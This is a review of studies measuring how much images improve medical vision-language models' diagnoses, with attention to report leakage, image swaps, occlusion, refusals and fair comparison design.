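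Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores should only be used to rank the models used in the filtering. Even those rankings are uncertain. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.1 before the filter and 2 points behind after it, but this reversal depends on about ten questions.

### Stress tests that change the answer options

Gu and colleagues, at Microsoft, approached the same problem by altering the questions. They also used 1,141 cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*), where images mattered much less than in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s quiz. GPT-5 scored 82.9% without the images and 86.6% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.9% and 84.8%. GPT-4o lost one point without the images, compared with almost 30 points on the *New England Journal* quiz. The *JAMA* cases include fuller histories, and GPT-4o evidently declined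 to answer mainly when the text contained little information.

The researchers replaced the wrong options in the 175 picture-dependent quiz questions with unrelated ones. This cut GPT-5's text-only score to chance and raised its score with the pictures from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the gain from the pictures grew from 29 points to 71. Neither gain is the true value of the pictures. With unrelated options, a model may be able to rule out three lung diseases just by recognising that the photograph shows a hand.

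Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they attribute to learned answer positions. But with images, it rose from 66.3% to 70.9% after the same shuffle. These changes amount to eight or ten questions and go in opposite directions, so they look more like ordinary variation between runs.

In another test without the images, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which a cautious model should have chosen. GPT-5's accuracy instead rose by 5 points, as though it had simply ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy rose for all the models, but o3's fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

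The robustness score combines five of the paper's tests into a number between 0 and 1, and it has a serious flaw. One component lowers the score when accuracy drops without the images. Another lowers it when accuracy stays above chance without the images, on questions that require them. A model is therefore penalised both for needing the images and for not needing them. The remaining components also penalise changes in accuracy. A model that always picked at random would show no change, apart from luck, and would get a perfect 1.

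The robustness score favors models that start with low accuracy, because they have less to lose, and this affects the comparison between generations. Putting the published results into the formula gives GPT-4o a robustness of about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.83. One reason is the test with 40 swapped pictures, in which GPT-5's accuracy fell 32 points while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. GPT-5 lost more because it had started much higher, and it was still right more often than GPT-4o with the swapped pictures. The accuracy figures in these tests are informative, but the claim that newer models are becoming more brittle rests partly on the flawed robustness score.

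### Examination questions from Poland, Italy and Japan

National examinations offer questions that doctors wrote for other doctors, and real candidates' results for comparison. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) used 286 illustrated five-option questions from the examinations that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. They ran the text-only arm in mirage mode and sorted the questions by how much the image mattered. They judged that the answer depended mainly on the image in 140 questions, and that only 15 could be answered reliably from the text.

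The next table gives accuracy in percent and gains in points, with the two groups of questions pooled for the overall figures.

| Model | Text only | Text plus image | Image gain | Gain on the 140 image-dominant questions | Gain on the other 146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, reasoning on | 67.8 | 79.0 | 11.2 | 19.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, reasoning off | 62.9 | 78.0 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 1.4 |
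| Gemma 4 (31B) | 52.8 | 60.8 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 61.2 | 64.3 | 3.1 | 7.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reasoning on | 53.5 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 7.1 | −3.4 |
| LLaVA-Bielik (11B) | 37.1 | 38.5 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 3.4 |

GPT-5.6-sol gained the most from the images, and nearly all of its gain came from the questions that depend on them. It gained less when it reasoned first, because reasoning improved its accuracy more without the image than with it. On the image-dominant questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.3% without the image, but only from 72.1% to 73.6% with it.

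One question shows how that is possible. It comes with a CT scan of a patient's head after an injury and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four of the statements describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. In the fifth, the cause is torn veins beneath that membrane, which produce a different kind of bleeding. The fifth statement is clearly the odd one out, even without the scan. On a separate set of questions that never had images, GPT-5.6-sol chose the right answer 42.9% of the time when given only the answer options and not the question.

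Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of images, partly because removing the question usually lowered their scores more than removing the image. That is weak evidence, because without the question neither a model nor a human candidate can tell whether to pick the true statement or the false one. They also point out that every model did worse on the image-dominant questions even with the images. But they don't report human scores for those questions, which may be harder for everyone. Across the 252 questions with usable records, human candidates averaged 70.1% and GPT-5.6-sol scored 77.8%.

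For *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) picked 60 questions from an Italian state examination for doctors that explicitly require looking at an image, and replaced each image with a blank one. GPT-5-mini fell from 88.0% to 79.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82.8% to 77.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 83.7% to 81.3%. Asking each question ten times reduced the effect of random variation in the answers, but the sample was still small, and Gemini's drop amounts to only one or two questions.

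GPT-4o's score fell much further, from 83.2% to 55.3%. Felizzi and colleagues treat this as the strongest evidence that a model uses the images, and they recommend similar models for work that depends on images. But they also report that the drop came largely from refusals to answer. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than GPT-4o with the images.

The other models invented findings that fit their answers. GPT-5-mini, shown a blank in place of a heart tracing, described a slow rhythm in which the upper chambers beat faster than the lower ones, and correctly diagnosed complete heart block. Gemini 2.0 Flash invented findings for two missing brain scans and got the type of scan wrong.

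Nakao, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, tested the original GPT-4V on 108 illustrated questions from February 2023, a year after its training data ended. The model answered 78 correctly without the images and 73 with them. Adding the images turned 7 wrong answers right and 12 right answers wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

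The researchers also read the explanations behind those 19 changes. Most of the changes had no visible connection with what the images showed. GPT-4V had interpreted the image properly and relied on it in only 2 of the 7 answers that became correct. Only 4 of the 12 answers that became wrong went wrong because it misread the image or read too little from it. The newer commercial models that Xun and colleagues tested did gain from the images in the Japanese physicians' examination.

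### Questions written to give nothing away

Question writers can avoid most of these clues if they plan for them. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) built a test of 9,000 questions on 1,000 CT and MRI images that experts had already labelled with a body part and a disease. They filled fixed templates with the labels, so the wording of a question reveals nothing about the patient. In questions about the disease, all the diseases offered as answers affect the same body part, and one option is always "no pathology seen".

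Without the images, the models tested scored about 25% on the four-option questions, which is chance, and 2–10% on open questions. Some of their correct answers came from choosing "no pathology seen", which is right for the normal scans.

Since the text doesn't help answer these questions, how far a model scores above chance fairly directly measures how well it reads the images. Scores for identifying the disease were low. Given four options, GPT-5 chose the right disease in 41.2% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 44.4%, and InternVL3.5-14B, the best model, in 47.1%. On open questions, GPT-5 named the disease 15.8% of the time and MedGemma, the best model on these, 30.6%. Models were much better at recognising the body part, and most scored near 90% on the four-option questions.

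GPT-5 did even worse when asked whether a scan showed anything abnormal, answering correctly 27.5% of the time. Since 28.1% of the images are normal, it would have scored about the same by always answering that nothing was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite tendency, diagnosing diseases from images that didn't exist. The prompts may explain the difference, since the Stanford team asked for a final diagnosis, which suggests there is something to find.

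Removing every clue from the text also removes the patient's history, and a radiologist would struggle with some of these questions too. A single slice labelled "soft tissue edema" could show swelling from a sprain, an infection or an operation, and a doctor would normally know which before opening the scan. RadImageNet-VQA therefore can't measure how much an image adds when the model already knows why the patient came in.

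## Chest X-rays with leaked reports and altered images

Hospitals rarely take a chest X-ray without a stated reason, so a radiologist usually knows something about the patient before looking at it. Public collections of chest X-rays often include the radiologists' reports, which give researchers plenty of text to pair with the images. But radiologists wrote most of that text after seeing the X-ray.

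### Which parts of a report are fair to use

A report usually has three parts. An invented one for a man with heart failure might look like this:

| Part | When someone writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Before anyone reads the X-ray | Breathless for three days, known heart failure |
| Findings | After the radiologist has looked at it | Enlarged heart, both costophrenic angles blunted |
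| Impression | After the radiologist has looked at it | Small pleural effusions on both sides |

A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung. It collects at the bottom of the chest and blunts the costophrenic angles, the sharp corners that a healthy lung shows there. A model might guess from the indication that the man has an effusion, because heart failure often causes one, but it doesn't need to guess if it can read the findings or the impression.

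Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, measured how much this matters. Using 15,000 examinations with two images each, they trained small classifiers to detect five findings, including effusions and an enlarged heart. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on 1,349 test examinations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

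| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 |
| Findings and impression with two images | 0.953 |

The indication is the only fair text baseline here, because it is the only part of the report that exists when a model could still help read the X-ray. Adding the images to the indication raised the AUROC by 0.031, about 12% of the gap between the indication-only score and a perfect one. Adding the same images to the findings and impression lowered the AUROC. Anyone who used the full report as the text-only arm would conclude that X-rays make detection worse, even though the radiologist based the findings and impression on those X-rays.

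The gain of 0.031 is uncertain, because the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap and Shahid and Iqbal list no paired test for this comparison. A better model would probably achieve a larger gain, because they used an image encoder trained on everyday photographs without adapting it to X-rays.

An indication can also contain strong clues, such as the man's heart failure, but a model may fairly use them because his doctor has them too. Only seven indications in the test set directly named one of the target findings, and deleting the names of the findings changed the AUROC by about 0.001. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) also argues for considering clinical notes when judging X-ray models, since an average score can hide differences between groups of patients.

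### Why deleting disease names doesn't stop the leak

Shahid and Iqbal tried to remove the leaked answers from the full reports by deleting the names of the five findings. The AUROC from text alone fell only from 0.979 to 0.974, and to 0.973 when they also deleted synonyms and descriptive phrases. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the rare positive cases, fell further, from 0.836 to 0.749, but was still more than three times the 0.231 reached with the images and indication together.

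For example, without the words "pleural effusions", the invented report's impression still describes something small on both sides, and its findings still mention the blunted angles. A report can also rule out all five findings without naming any of them, for instance by describing the chest as normal. That matters because each finding was present in only 3% to 11% of the test examinations.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniMod*, went further and deleted whole sentences. They were training a model to detect pleural effusions, which 97% of the radiologists' impressions in their collection mentioned. After removing every sentence containing "effusion" or "pleural fluid", they counted no direct leaks. A model trained on the remaining text still had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.909 for one trained on the X-rays.

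### When the right answers come from the report

Both experiments also took their correct answers from the reports. Researchers can seldom afford to have radiologists relabel thousands of X-rays, so they use software to list the findings mentioned in each report. If a model then receives the same report as input, the test is circular because the correct answers came from that report.

Suppose a radiologist misjudged 50 of 1,000 X-rays. A model that copied the reports would score 100%, while one that read every X-ray perfectly would score 95%. Giving the X-rays to the model that copies reports could only lower its score, even if they helped it correct the radiologist's mistakes.

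In *Modalens* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 X-rays with labels of this kind. They asked it 14 yes-or-no questions about each X-ray, such as whether it showed a fracture. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on cases where the right answer is yes and the accuracy on cases where it is no. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0.5.

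| | Without the X-ray | With the X-ray | Effect of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.500 | 0.665 | +0.165 |
| Question and report | 0.770 | 0.717 | −0.053 |

The X-ray raised the score when there was no report and lowered it when there was one. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

$$(0.717 - 0.770) - (0.665 - 0.500) = -0.218$$

A negative interaction is not a fault in itself, because text and images often point to the same disease, and whichever comes second then adds less. The same calculation for Shahid and Iqbal's images and indication gives (0.780 − 0.749) − (0.694 − 0.500), or −0.163, even though the images still helped. MedGemma's result needs explaining because the X-ray lowered its score.

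Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warn against concluding that the X-rays misled the model. Scoring against their labels measures agreement with the report, so the drop shows only that MedGemma's answers moved away from the report. With the X-ray, MedGemma identified 83% of the findings labelled present, up from 77% without it, but it also answered yes for 40% of those labelled absent, up from 23%. Some of these extra findings may have been real, because the labels count anything the report doesn't mention as absent.

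But MedGemma also tends to answer yes. When it was given both the report and the X-ray and asked about medical devices such as tubes, it answered yes for 92% of the X-rays labelled as having none. Given only the X-ray, it answered yes every time. So at least on this question, the extra answers are poor evidence that it detected something the radiologist had left out.

The gain of 0.165 without the report is also partly misleading. It pools all 14 questions, so a model can get part of it by answering "no" more often for rare findings than for common ones, without distinguishing between patients. When the researchers scored each question separately and averaged the results, the gain was 0.076 and the interaction was −0.128.

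### How a report makes the model less sensitive to the X-ray

The same researchers then kept the question and the report but replaced each X-ray with another, usually of the same patient on a different date. MedGemma changed 4.3% of its answers. Without the report, it changed 20.9% after the same replacements.

A long prompt might distract a model from the image whatever it says. To check this, the researchers ran a smaller version with one question per X-ray and varied the text:

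| Text shown with the X-ray | Answers changed by a new X-ray (%) |
|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4 |
| One sentence stating the answer | 3.1 |
| Unrelated prose of the same length | 8.2 |
| No text | 10.3 |
| Report without the sentences about the finding | 11.6 |

A single sentence containing the answer had a far larger effect than a page of unrelated prose, so length explains little of the effect. When the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences to state the opposite, MedGemma agreed with the original label in only about 4% of cases. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

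Following the report isn't necessarily a mistake, because the report records how an expert read the X-ray. The X-ray also affected the model more than the number of changed answers suggests. In the main experiment, even with the report present, about a third of the replacements shifted the odds of yes against no by a factor of at least 1.6, usually without changing the answer.

### Text that crowds out the image during training

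Text that contains the answer can also stop a model from learning to read the image. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and if the text alone gives the right answer, reading the image can correct few further errors.

Gu, Lin and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, on 7,000 chest X-rays with their cleaned reports. Half of the patients had an effusion. With ordinary training on both inputs, the model's AUROC was 0.908, no better than with the X-rays alone and well below the 0.961 with the reports alone.

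Their method, UniMod, makes the model predict the diagnosis three times, from the X-ray, from the text and from both, and penalises errors in each prediction. It also trains the model to represent a patient's X-ray and text in similar ways. This raised the AUROC to 0.966, 0.005 above text alone. The text was written by someone who had seen the X-ray, so this small gain is weak evidence of how much an X-ray adds to a patient's history. On photographs of the retina with doctors' notes, where the text was less informative, UniMod detected glaucoma with an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.814 from text alone and 0.716 from ordinary training on both photographs and notes.

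The researchers also measured the text and image sides of the ordinarily trained X-ray model separately. The text side had an AUROC of 0.91 and the image side 0.33, and the researchers present the gap of 0.58 as the size of the text shortcut. But an image score that far below 0.5 means the image side tended to rank patients with an effusion below those without one. Reversing its predictions would give 0.67, so the image side held some information about effusions. Ordinary training penalises errors only in the combined answer, so the image side was never trained to rank patients correctly on its own.

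### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

A second way to study the role of the image is to keep the text the same and change the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions and no reports. In one test, they replaced each X-ray with one that had the opposite correct answer. In another, they used a different patient's X-ray with the same correct answer, as a control for models that might change their answer whenever the image changes.

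Let O be the share of a model's correct answers that change when the new X-ray calls for the opposite answer, and S the share that change when the new X-ray calls for the same answer. (The researchers report S as its complement, the share that stay the same.) Their main measure, the swap specificity premium, is the difference:

$$\text{SSP} = O - S$$

A perfect reader would score 100, while a model that ignores the X-ray or changes its answers at random would score 0.

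The next table shows these results for the eight systems, in percent. The last column is balanced accuracy on the questions that need the image.

| System | Input | O | S | SSP | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | X-ray only | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | X-ray and question | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | X-ray and question | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 | 57.4 |
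| Qwen3-VL-32B | X-ray and question | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | X-ray and question | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | X-ray and question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text version | Question only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.3 |

(Gemma's SSP differs slightly from O − S because it covers only the cases with valid answers to both swaps.)

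The first four systems used the X-ray, and the results were similar on questions from a second hospital's collection. Mistral changed 15% of its correct answers when the right answer changed, and almost as many when the right answer stayed the same, so it was reacting to something in the pictures that had little to do with the finding. Without the control, the 15% would have looked like modest use of the X-ray.

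### Questions that need the image

Across all 2,548 questions, the text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%. It scored higher than Mistral and LLaVA-Med, which had the X-rays, but 13.5 points lower than Gemma, the best vision-language model tested. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, described text-only models as comparable in accuracy to those with images. The revised figures no longer support that as a general claim.

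The overall score mixes very different questions. In 452 of them, the finding was present, and the text-only model got 91.8% right because it nearly always answered yes. Gemma scored 4.5 points lower on those that both models answered. A high score here does not show skill at reading X-rays, as was also true for the text-only model that topped another chest X-ray test.

The 1,976 questions that need the image are harder to answer from the wording alone. In 1,400 of them, the researchers asked the same question about patients with and without the finding, so the wording can't reveal the answer. The other 576 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. Across both types, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's, Qwen's was 7.7 points higher and MedGemma-1.5's was 4.6 points higher. Each comparison counts only the questions that both models answered.

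These leads came from the questions about findings. On the report sentences, Gemma and Qwen had almost the same balanced accuracy as the text-only model. Without an X-ray, the text-only model declined to judge many of the sentences and asked for the image. It caught about a third of the false sentences it did judge.

The mix of questions can also distort comparisons with doctors. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time. On 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and no system scored above 73%. The June version had said that models that use the image reach the level of radiologists, but none did on this balanced set.

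### What a swap can't tell apart

A positive SSP proves that a model's answers depend on something in the X-ray that tends to go with the finding, but not necessarily on the finding itself. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model could answer yes whenever the X-ray shows a drain. The swap would usually remove the drain along with the collapsed lung, so the model would pass.

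The direction of the X-ray beam can also be a clue, because very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, with the beam coming from the front instead of the back. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only swaps between X-rays taken from the same direction, the four systems' SSP fell from 23–42 to 16–34. Beam direction may therefore explain part of the original effect, although the smaller set may also have contained a different mix of findings.

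### Hiding the finding

To test whether the systems relied on the right part of the image, the researchers took the 452 X-rays on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, blacked out the boxed area, and counted how many correct answers changed. As controls, they blacked out an area of the same size either in a far corner or at a comparable place in the chest, usually the mirror-image position on the other side.

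The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed. The two radiologists saw 100 of the X-rays.

| Reader | Finding hidden | Comparable area hidden | Corner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| First radiologist | 38.4 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Second radiologist | 13.3 | not tested | 0 |

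MedGemma seems to depend heavily on the marked area when covering it is compared with covering a corner of the image. The effect is about a third smaller when the comparison is with covering a similar part of the chest, because a black rectangle anywhere over a lung disrupts the model's reading and may hide part of a disease that affects both sides.

A model can have a small number in the first column and still rely on the X-ray. The RAD-DINO classifier receives only the X-ray and had the highest SSP of all, yet hiding the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It must have used the rest of the picture, whether for real signs of the disease or for things that accompany it. The second radiologist also kept most of their correct answers.

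The boxes were part of the problem. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. The worst case was fluid within the lungs, which spreads too widely for a single box to contain. Hiding a region can therefore show that a model depends on it, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model didn't use the X-ray.

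The models' confidence doesn't help to separate correct answers that changed when the finding was hidden from those that didn't. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for the answers that changed and 99.7% for those that didn't. Qwen's was 82.3% and 93.5%.

### Blank images, noise and a photograph of a cat

Researchers more often replace the image with something that contains no information. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared this with swapping images on about 2,500 questions asking whether a finding was present. The table gives percentages, and the accuracy figures come from a smaller set of questions with checked answers.

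| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed by a blank image | Answers changed by another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 74.8 | 15.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 71.2 | 33.6 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 68.4 | 28.8 | 26.4 |

Random noise gave results within 2% of those for the blank image. The most accurate model changed its answers least, and Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it relies partly on which answers are usually correct for such questions instead of on the X-ray.

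That may be right, but these figures can't establish it, because they don't show how often the answers should have changed. The researchers picked the other patient at random, without matching the right answers. If a share p of patients have a finding, the right answer differs between two random patients with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

For a finding that 10% of patients have, this is 18%, so a perfect reader would change fewer answers than MedGemma-27B, which changed 19.6%. For a finding that half of patients have, it is 50%, and 19.6% would be very low. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding in advance whether each swap should change the answer.

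Another result in *PSF-Med* suggests that MedGemma-27B did use the X-rays. The researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning and counted how often a model contradicted itself. MedGemma-27B did so on 9.4% of questions with the real X-ray and about 15% with a blank one. MedGemma-4B's rate rose from 18% to 44% with the blank image, while CheXagent's hardly changed.

Another drawback of blank images and noise is that a model may respond sensibly to them. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with noise, and then with a photograph of a cat. For 1,562 of the cat photographs, Gemma replied that it couldn't answer "because there is no chest". Whenever Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 did answer a question about a finding, they answered no. That is sensible for a cat photograph, which shows no pleural effusion, but it meant that their accuracy depended entirely on how many of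 the right answers were no.

The choice of replacement for the X-ray can also change how much a model seems to depend on the image. Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers when it had no image, but at most 41% when noise replaced the X-ray. The RAD-DINO classifier can't refuse to answer or point out that something is wrong, and it reported disease in 84% of its answers about the cat picture.

### Using the X-ray without gaining from it

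If altering the X-ray never changes an answer, the X-ray can't have improved the model's accuracy. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the X-ray improved accuracy. Suppose a model says that the man with heart failure has an effusion, but says no when it receives a healthy person's X-ray instead. It clearly used his X-ray, but if it would also have said yes from the text alone ("breathless for three days, known heart failure"), the X-ray added nothing to its accuracy in his case.

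The audit's questions gave no such history. Gemma's 10.4-point lead is therefore over a different model that had no information about the patient. Shahid and Iqbal's results suggest how much a history could shrink such a lead. Their classifier scored 0.194 above chance with the two images alone, and the images added 0.031 once it had the indication. Neither Lotfinia and colleagues nor Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested a model with the indication as its only text, so their experiments don't show how much the X-ray would add for a doctor who already knows why the patient came in.

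## How to design a fair comparison

The seven experiments in the table used very different designs to measure what images add to a diagnosis. "Open" means the model had to name the disease without being given options, so a random guess would almost never be right.

| Experiment | Text in the arm without images | What replaced the images | Same model in both arms | Chance level | Analysis of the difference |
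|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues, quiz cases | Anything from four words to a full history | Nothing | Yes | 20% | Unpaired t-test |
| Zhou and colleagues | History | Nothing | Yes, except probably Qwen 3 | 20% | Unpaired chi-squared test |
| Nakao and colleagues | Exam question, usually with a history | Nothing | Yes | About 20% | Exact McNemar test (paired) |
| Hirosawa and colleagues | Case report with test results | Nothing | No | Open | Unpaired chi-squared test |
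| Mikhail and colleagues | History and descriptions of the figures | Written descriptions | Runs from different studies | Open | Unpaired chi-squared test |
| Pillai and colleagues | Scenario that included visual signs | Nothing | Yes | Open | Wilcoxon test, for treatment advice |
| Wu and colleagues | History | Nothing | Yes | Open | Separate confidence interval for each arm |

Only Nakao and colleagues gave one model the same questions with and without the images and then compared its diagnostic accuracy with a paired test. Wu and colleagues had the data to test the effect of the images this way but did not, although they used a paired test to check whether translating the histories mattered.

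### Deciding what to ask

Several teams compared a text-only model with a different model that also accepts images. Hirosawa and colleagues did this with case reports, and Busch and colleagues with radiology cases. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, also gave the two models different text. For 106 bone and joint cases, they gave GPT-4 the history with written imaging findings, and GPT-4V the history with the images.

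A buyer may reasonably want to compare the best text model with the best vision model. Suppose a hospital can choose between model A, which reads only text and correctly diagnoses 72% of the hospital's test cases, and model B, which correctly diagnoses 70% with images and 58% without. On accuracy alone, the hospital should buy A. But the two-point difference between A and B doesn't show that images add 12 points to B's accuracy.

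To measure image gain, researchers need to test the same model with and without the image, and to decide what text the image will be added to. A photograph might add a lot to a patient's own message but very little to a dermatologist's letter. In either case, the text should contain only what somebody could have known before reading the image. For chest X-rays, Shahid and Iqbal found that the reason for the examination was a fair baseline, but that the radiologist's findings gave away the answers. Mikhail and colleagues included descriptions of the figures in their text-only arm, which broke the rule about what the text should contain.

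### Changing nothing but the image

Using a model with the same name in both arms isn't enough, because companies update their products. Mikhail and colleagues took their text-only results from an earlier study, then ran the cases with figures and descriptions in February and March 2024 and those with figures alone in June and July. GPT-4 gave no definite diagnosis for 51.7% of cases with figures and descriptions and 41.2% with figures alone, so they had to ask it to pick the most likely one. They hadn't had this problem in the text-only study, and they suspect that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more cautious. If so, their comparison measured the effect of the update as well as that of the figures.

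Nakao and colleagues ran each question with and without its images on the same day, in a new chat each time. They point out that ChatGPT might still have used different models internally. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model through the API and alternating between runs with and without images, so that any unannounced change affects both.

The model's reasoning effort also has to be the same with and without images. Asadi and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to high with images and medium without them, because at the high setting it sometimes reasoned without end when the images were missing. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on a few datasets, which is some reassurance, but using medium for both conditions would have removed the mismatch.

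Tools such as web search should be off in both arms, or on in both if the question is how well the whole product works. Web search may have raised the scores that Zhou and colleagues reported. If search is on, the test cases must not be online.

The right prompt for a model that gets no image is less obvious. The fairest one for measuring image gain is probably what a doctor without a photograph would write, which wouldn't mention a photograph or ask for a guess. Asadi and colleagues argue that asking for a guess leads researchers to underestimate how many questions a model can answer without images. Running the text-only arm again with a different prompt would show how much the wording matters.

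Some models can't run without an image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced a general image test called MMStar, had to give two of the models it tested a plain grey picture. The same paper shows why researchers should report image resolution. GPT-4V scored 46.1% on MMStar at low resolution and 57.1% at high resolution, and that 11-point difference is as large as many of the gains from having an image.

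### A crossed design

Testing a model with and without the image measures how much the image improves its diagnoses for one kind of text. A crossed design tests every combination of text and image, so it also shows how that improvement depends on the text and whether the model responds to the image's content. The percentages below are invented results for a model diagnosing patients with rashes.

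| | No photograph | Patient's own photograph | Photograph of another disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's story | 40 | 60 | 28 |
| Patient's story and a doctor's description | 72 | 76 | 66 |

Adding the photograph raises the model's score by 20 points when the model has the patient's story, but by only 4 points once a doctor has described the rash. The model still uses the photograph in the second row, where it scores 10 points lower with the wrong photograph than with the right one (last column). The gain there is small because the description already covers most of what the photograph shows.

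Mikhail and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of descriptions and figures, leaving out the history alone. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested all four on chest X-rays and also swapped the images, but their more detailed text was the radiologist's report, which was also the source of their correct answers.

The choice of replacement image also matters. Lotfinia and colleagues needed two kinds of swapped X-ray, one that should change the answer and one that shouldn't. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* treats blank images, wrong images of the right type and unrelated images as separate conditions. A model may reject one of these and accept another.

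Researchers can also test how misleading text affects a model's diagnoses. Buckley and colleagues took the 348 quiz cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a fictional colleague's suggestion of a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and to 6.8% with a fictional patient history pointing to the wrong disease. Because they selected only cases the model had got right, and GPT-4V's answers often varied between two options, a second run on the unchanged images would probably have scored below 100%. Falls this large can't be mostly chance, but a smaller fall could be, so the right baseline is a rerun without the misleading text.

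### Refusals and unsure answers

When a model refuses to answer without the image, its refusals can inflate the measured gain from adding the image, as happened with GPT-4o in the tests by Gu, Fu and colleagues. Models can also lose marks because they answer in the wrong format.

The MMStar researchers reduced both problems by putting two solved examples in the prompt. The average score of Qwen1.5-72B, a text-only model, rose from 26.9% to 43.6% on six general image tests given without the images. The examples contained no information about the missing images, so 26.9% would have been a misleadingly low baseline.

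Giving the model an explicit way to decline makes refusals easier to count, but the researchers still have to decide what they are worth. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave models brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. The models could also answer "unsure". On one type of scan, their percentages correspond to these counts:

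| Model | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 35 | 8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 43 | 16 | 31 |

If "unsure" counts as wrong, GPT-5.4 leads by 52% to 48%. Among the cases where each model gave a diagnosis, MedGemma leads by 73% to 57%. If "unsure" earns half a mark, which is what a coin toss between the two diseases would earn on average, MedGemma leads by 65% to 57%. None of these rules is right for every purpose. A model used for triage should get some credit for passing a difficult case to a doctor, but a model that almost never gives a diagnosis isn't much use.

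Researchers should choose a main scoring rule before they see the results, report the number of refusals with and without the image, and report the scores under a second rule. If the gain from adding the image shrinks from 15 points to 5 when refusals no longer count as wrong, most of the original gain came from fewer refusals.

### Graders who don't know the arm

Without answer options, someone has to decide whether "small-vessel vasculitis" counts as correct when the diagnosis is a more specific disease. A doctor who expects images to help might grade answers from the image arm more generously.

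Hirosawa and colleagues reused the grades from an earlier study for their text-only lists and graded the GPT-4V lists separately. Any difference in strictness between the two rounds of grading would have looked like an effect of the images. Wu and colleagues used a better procedure. Two radiologists agreed well on 50 trial cases, then graded shuffled answers on a screen that showed only the history, the correct diagnosis and the model's list. Wu and colleagues don't state whether the graders knew which lists were made with images, but the screen didn't show this.

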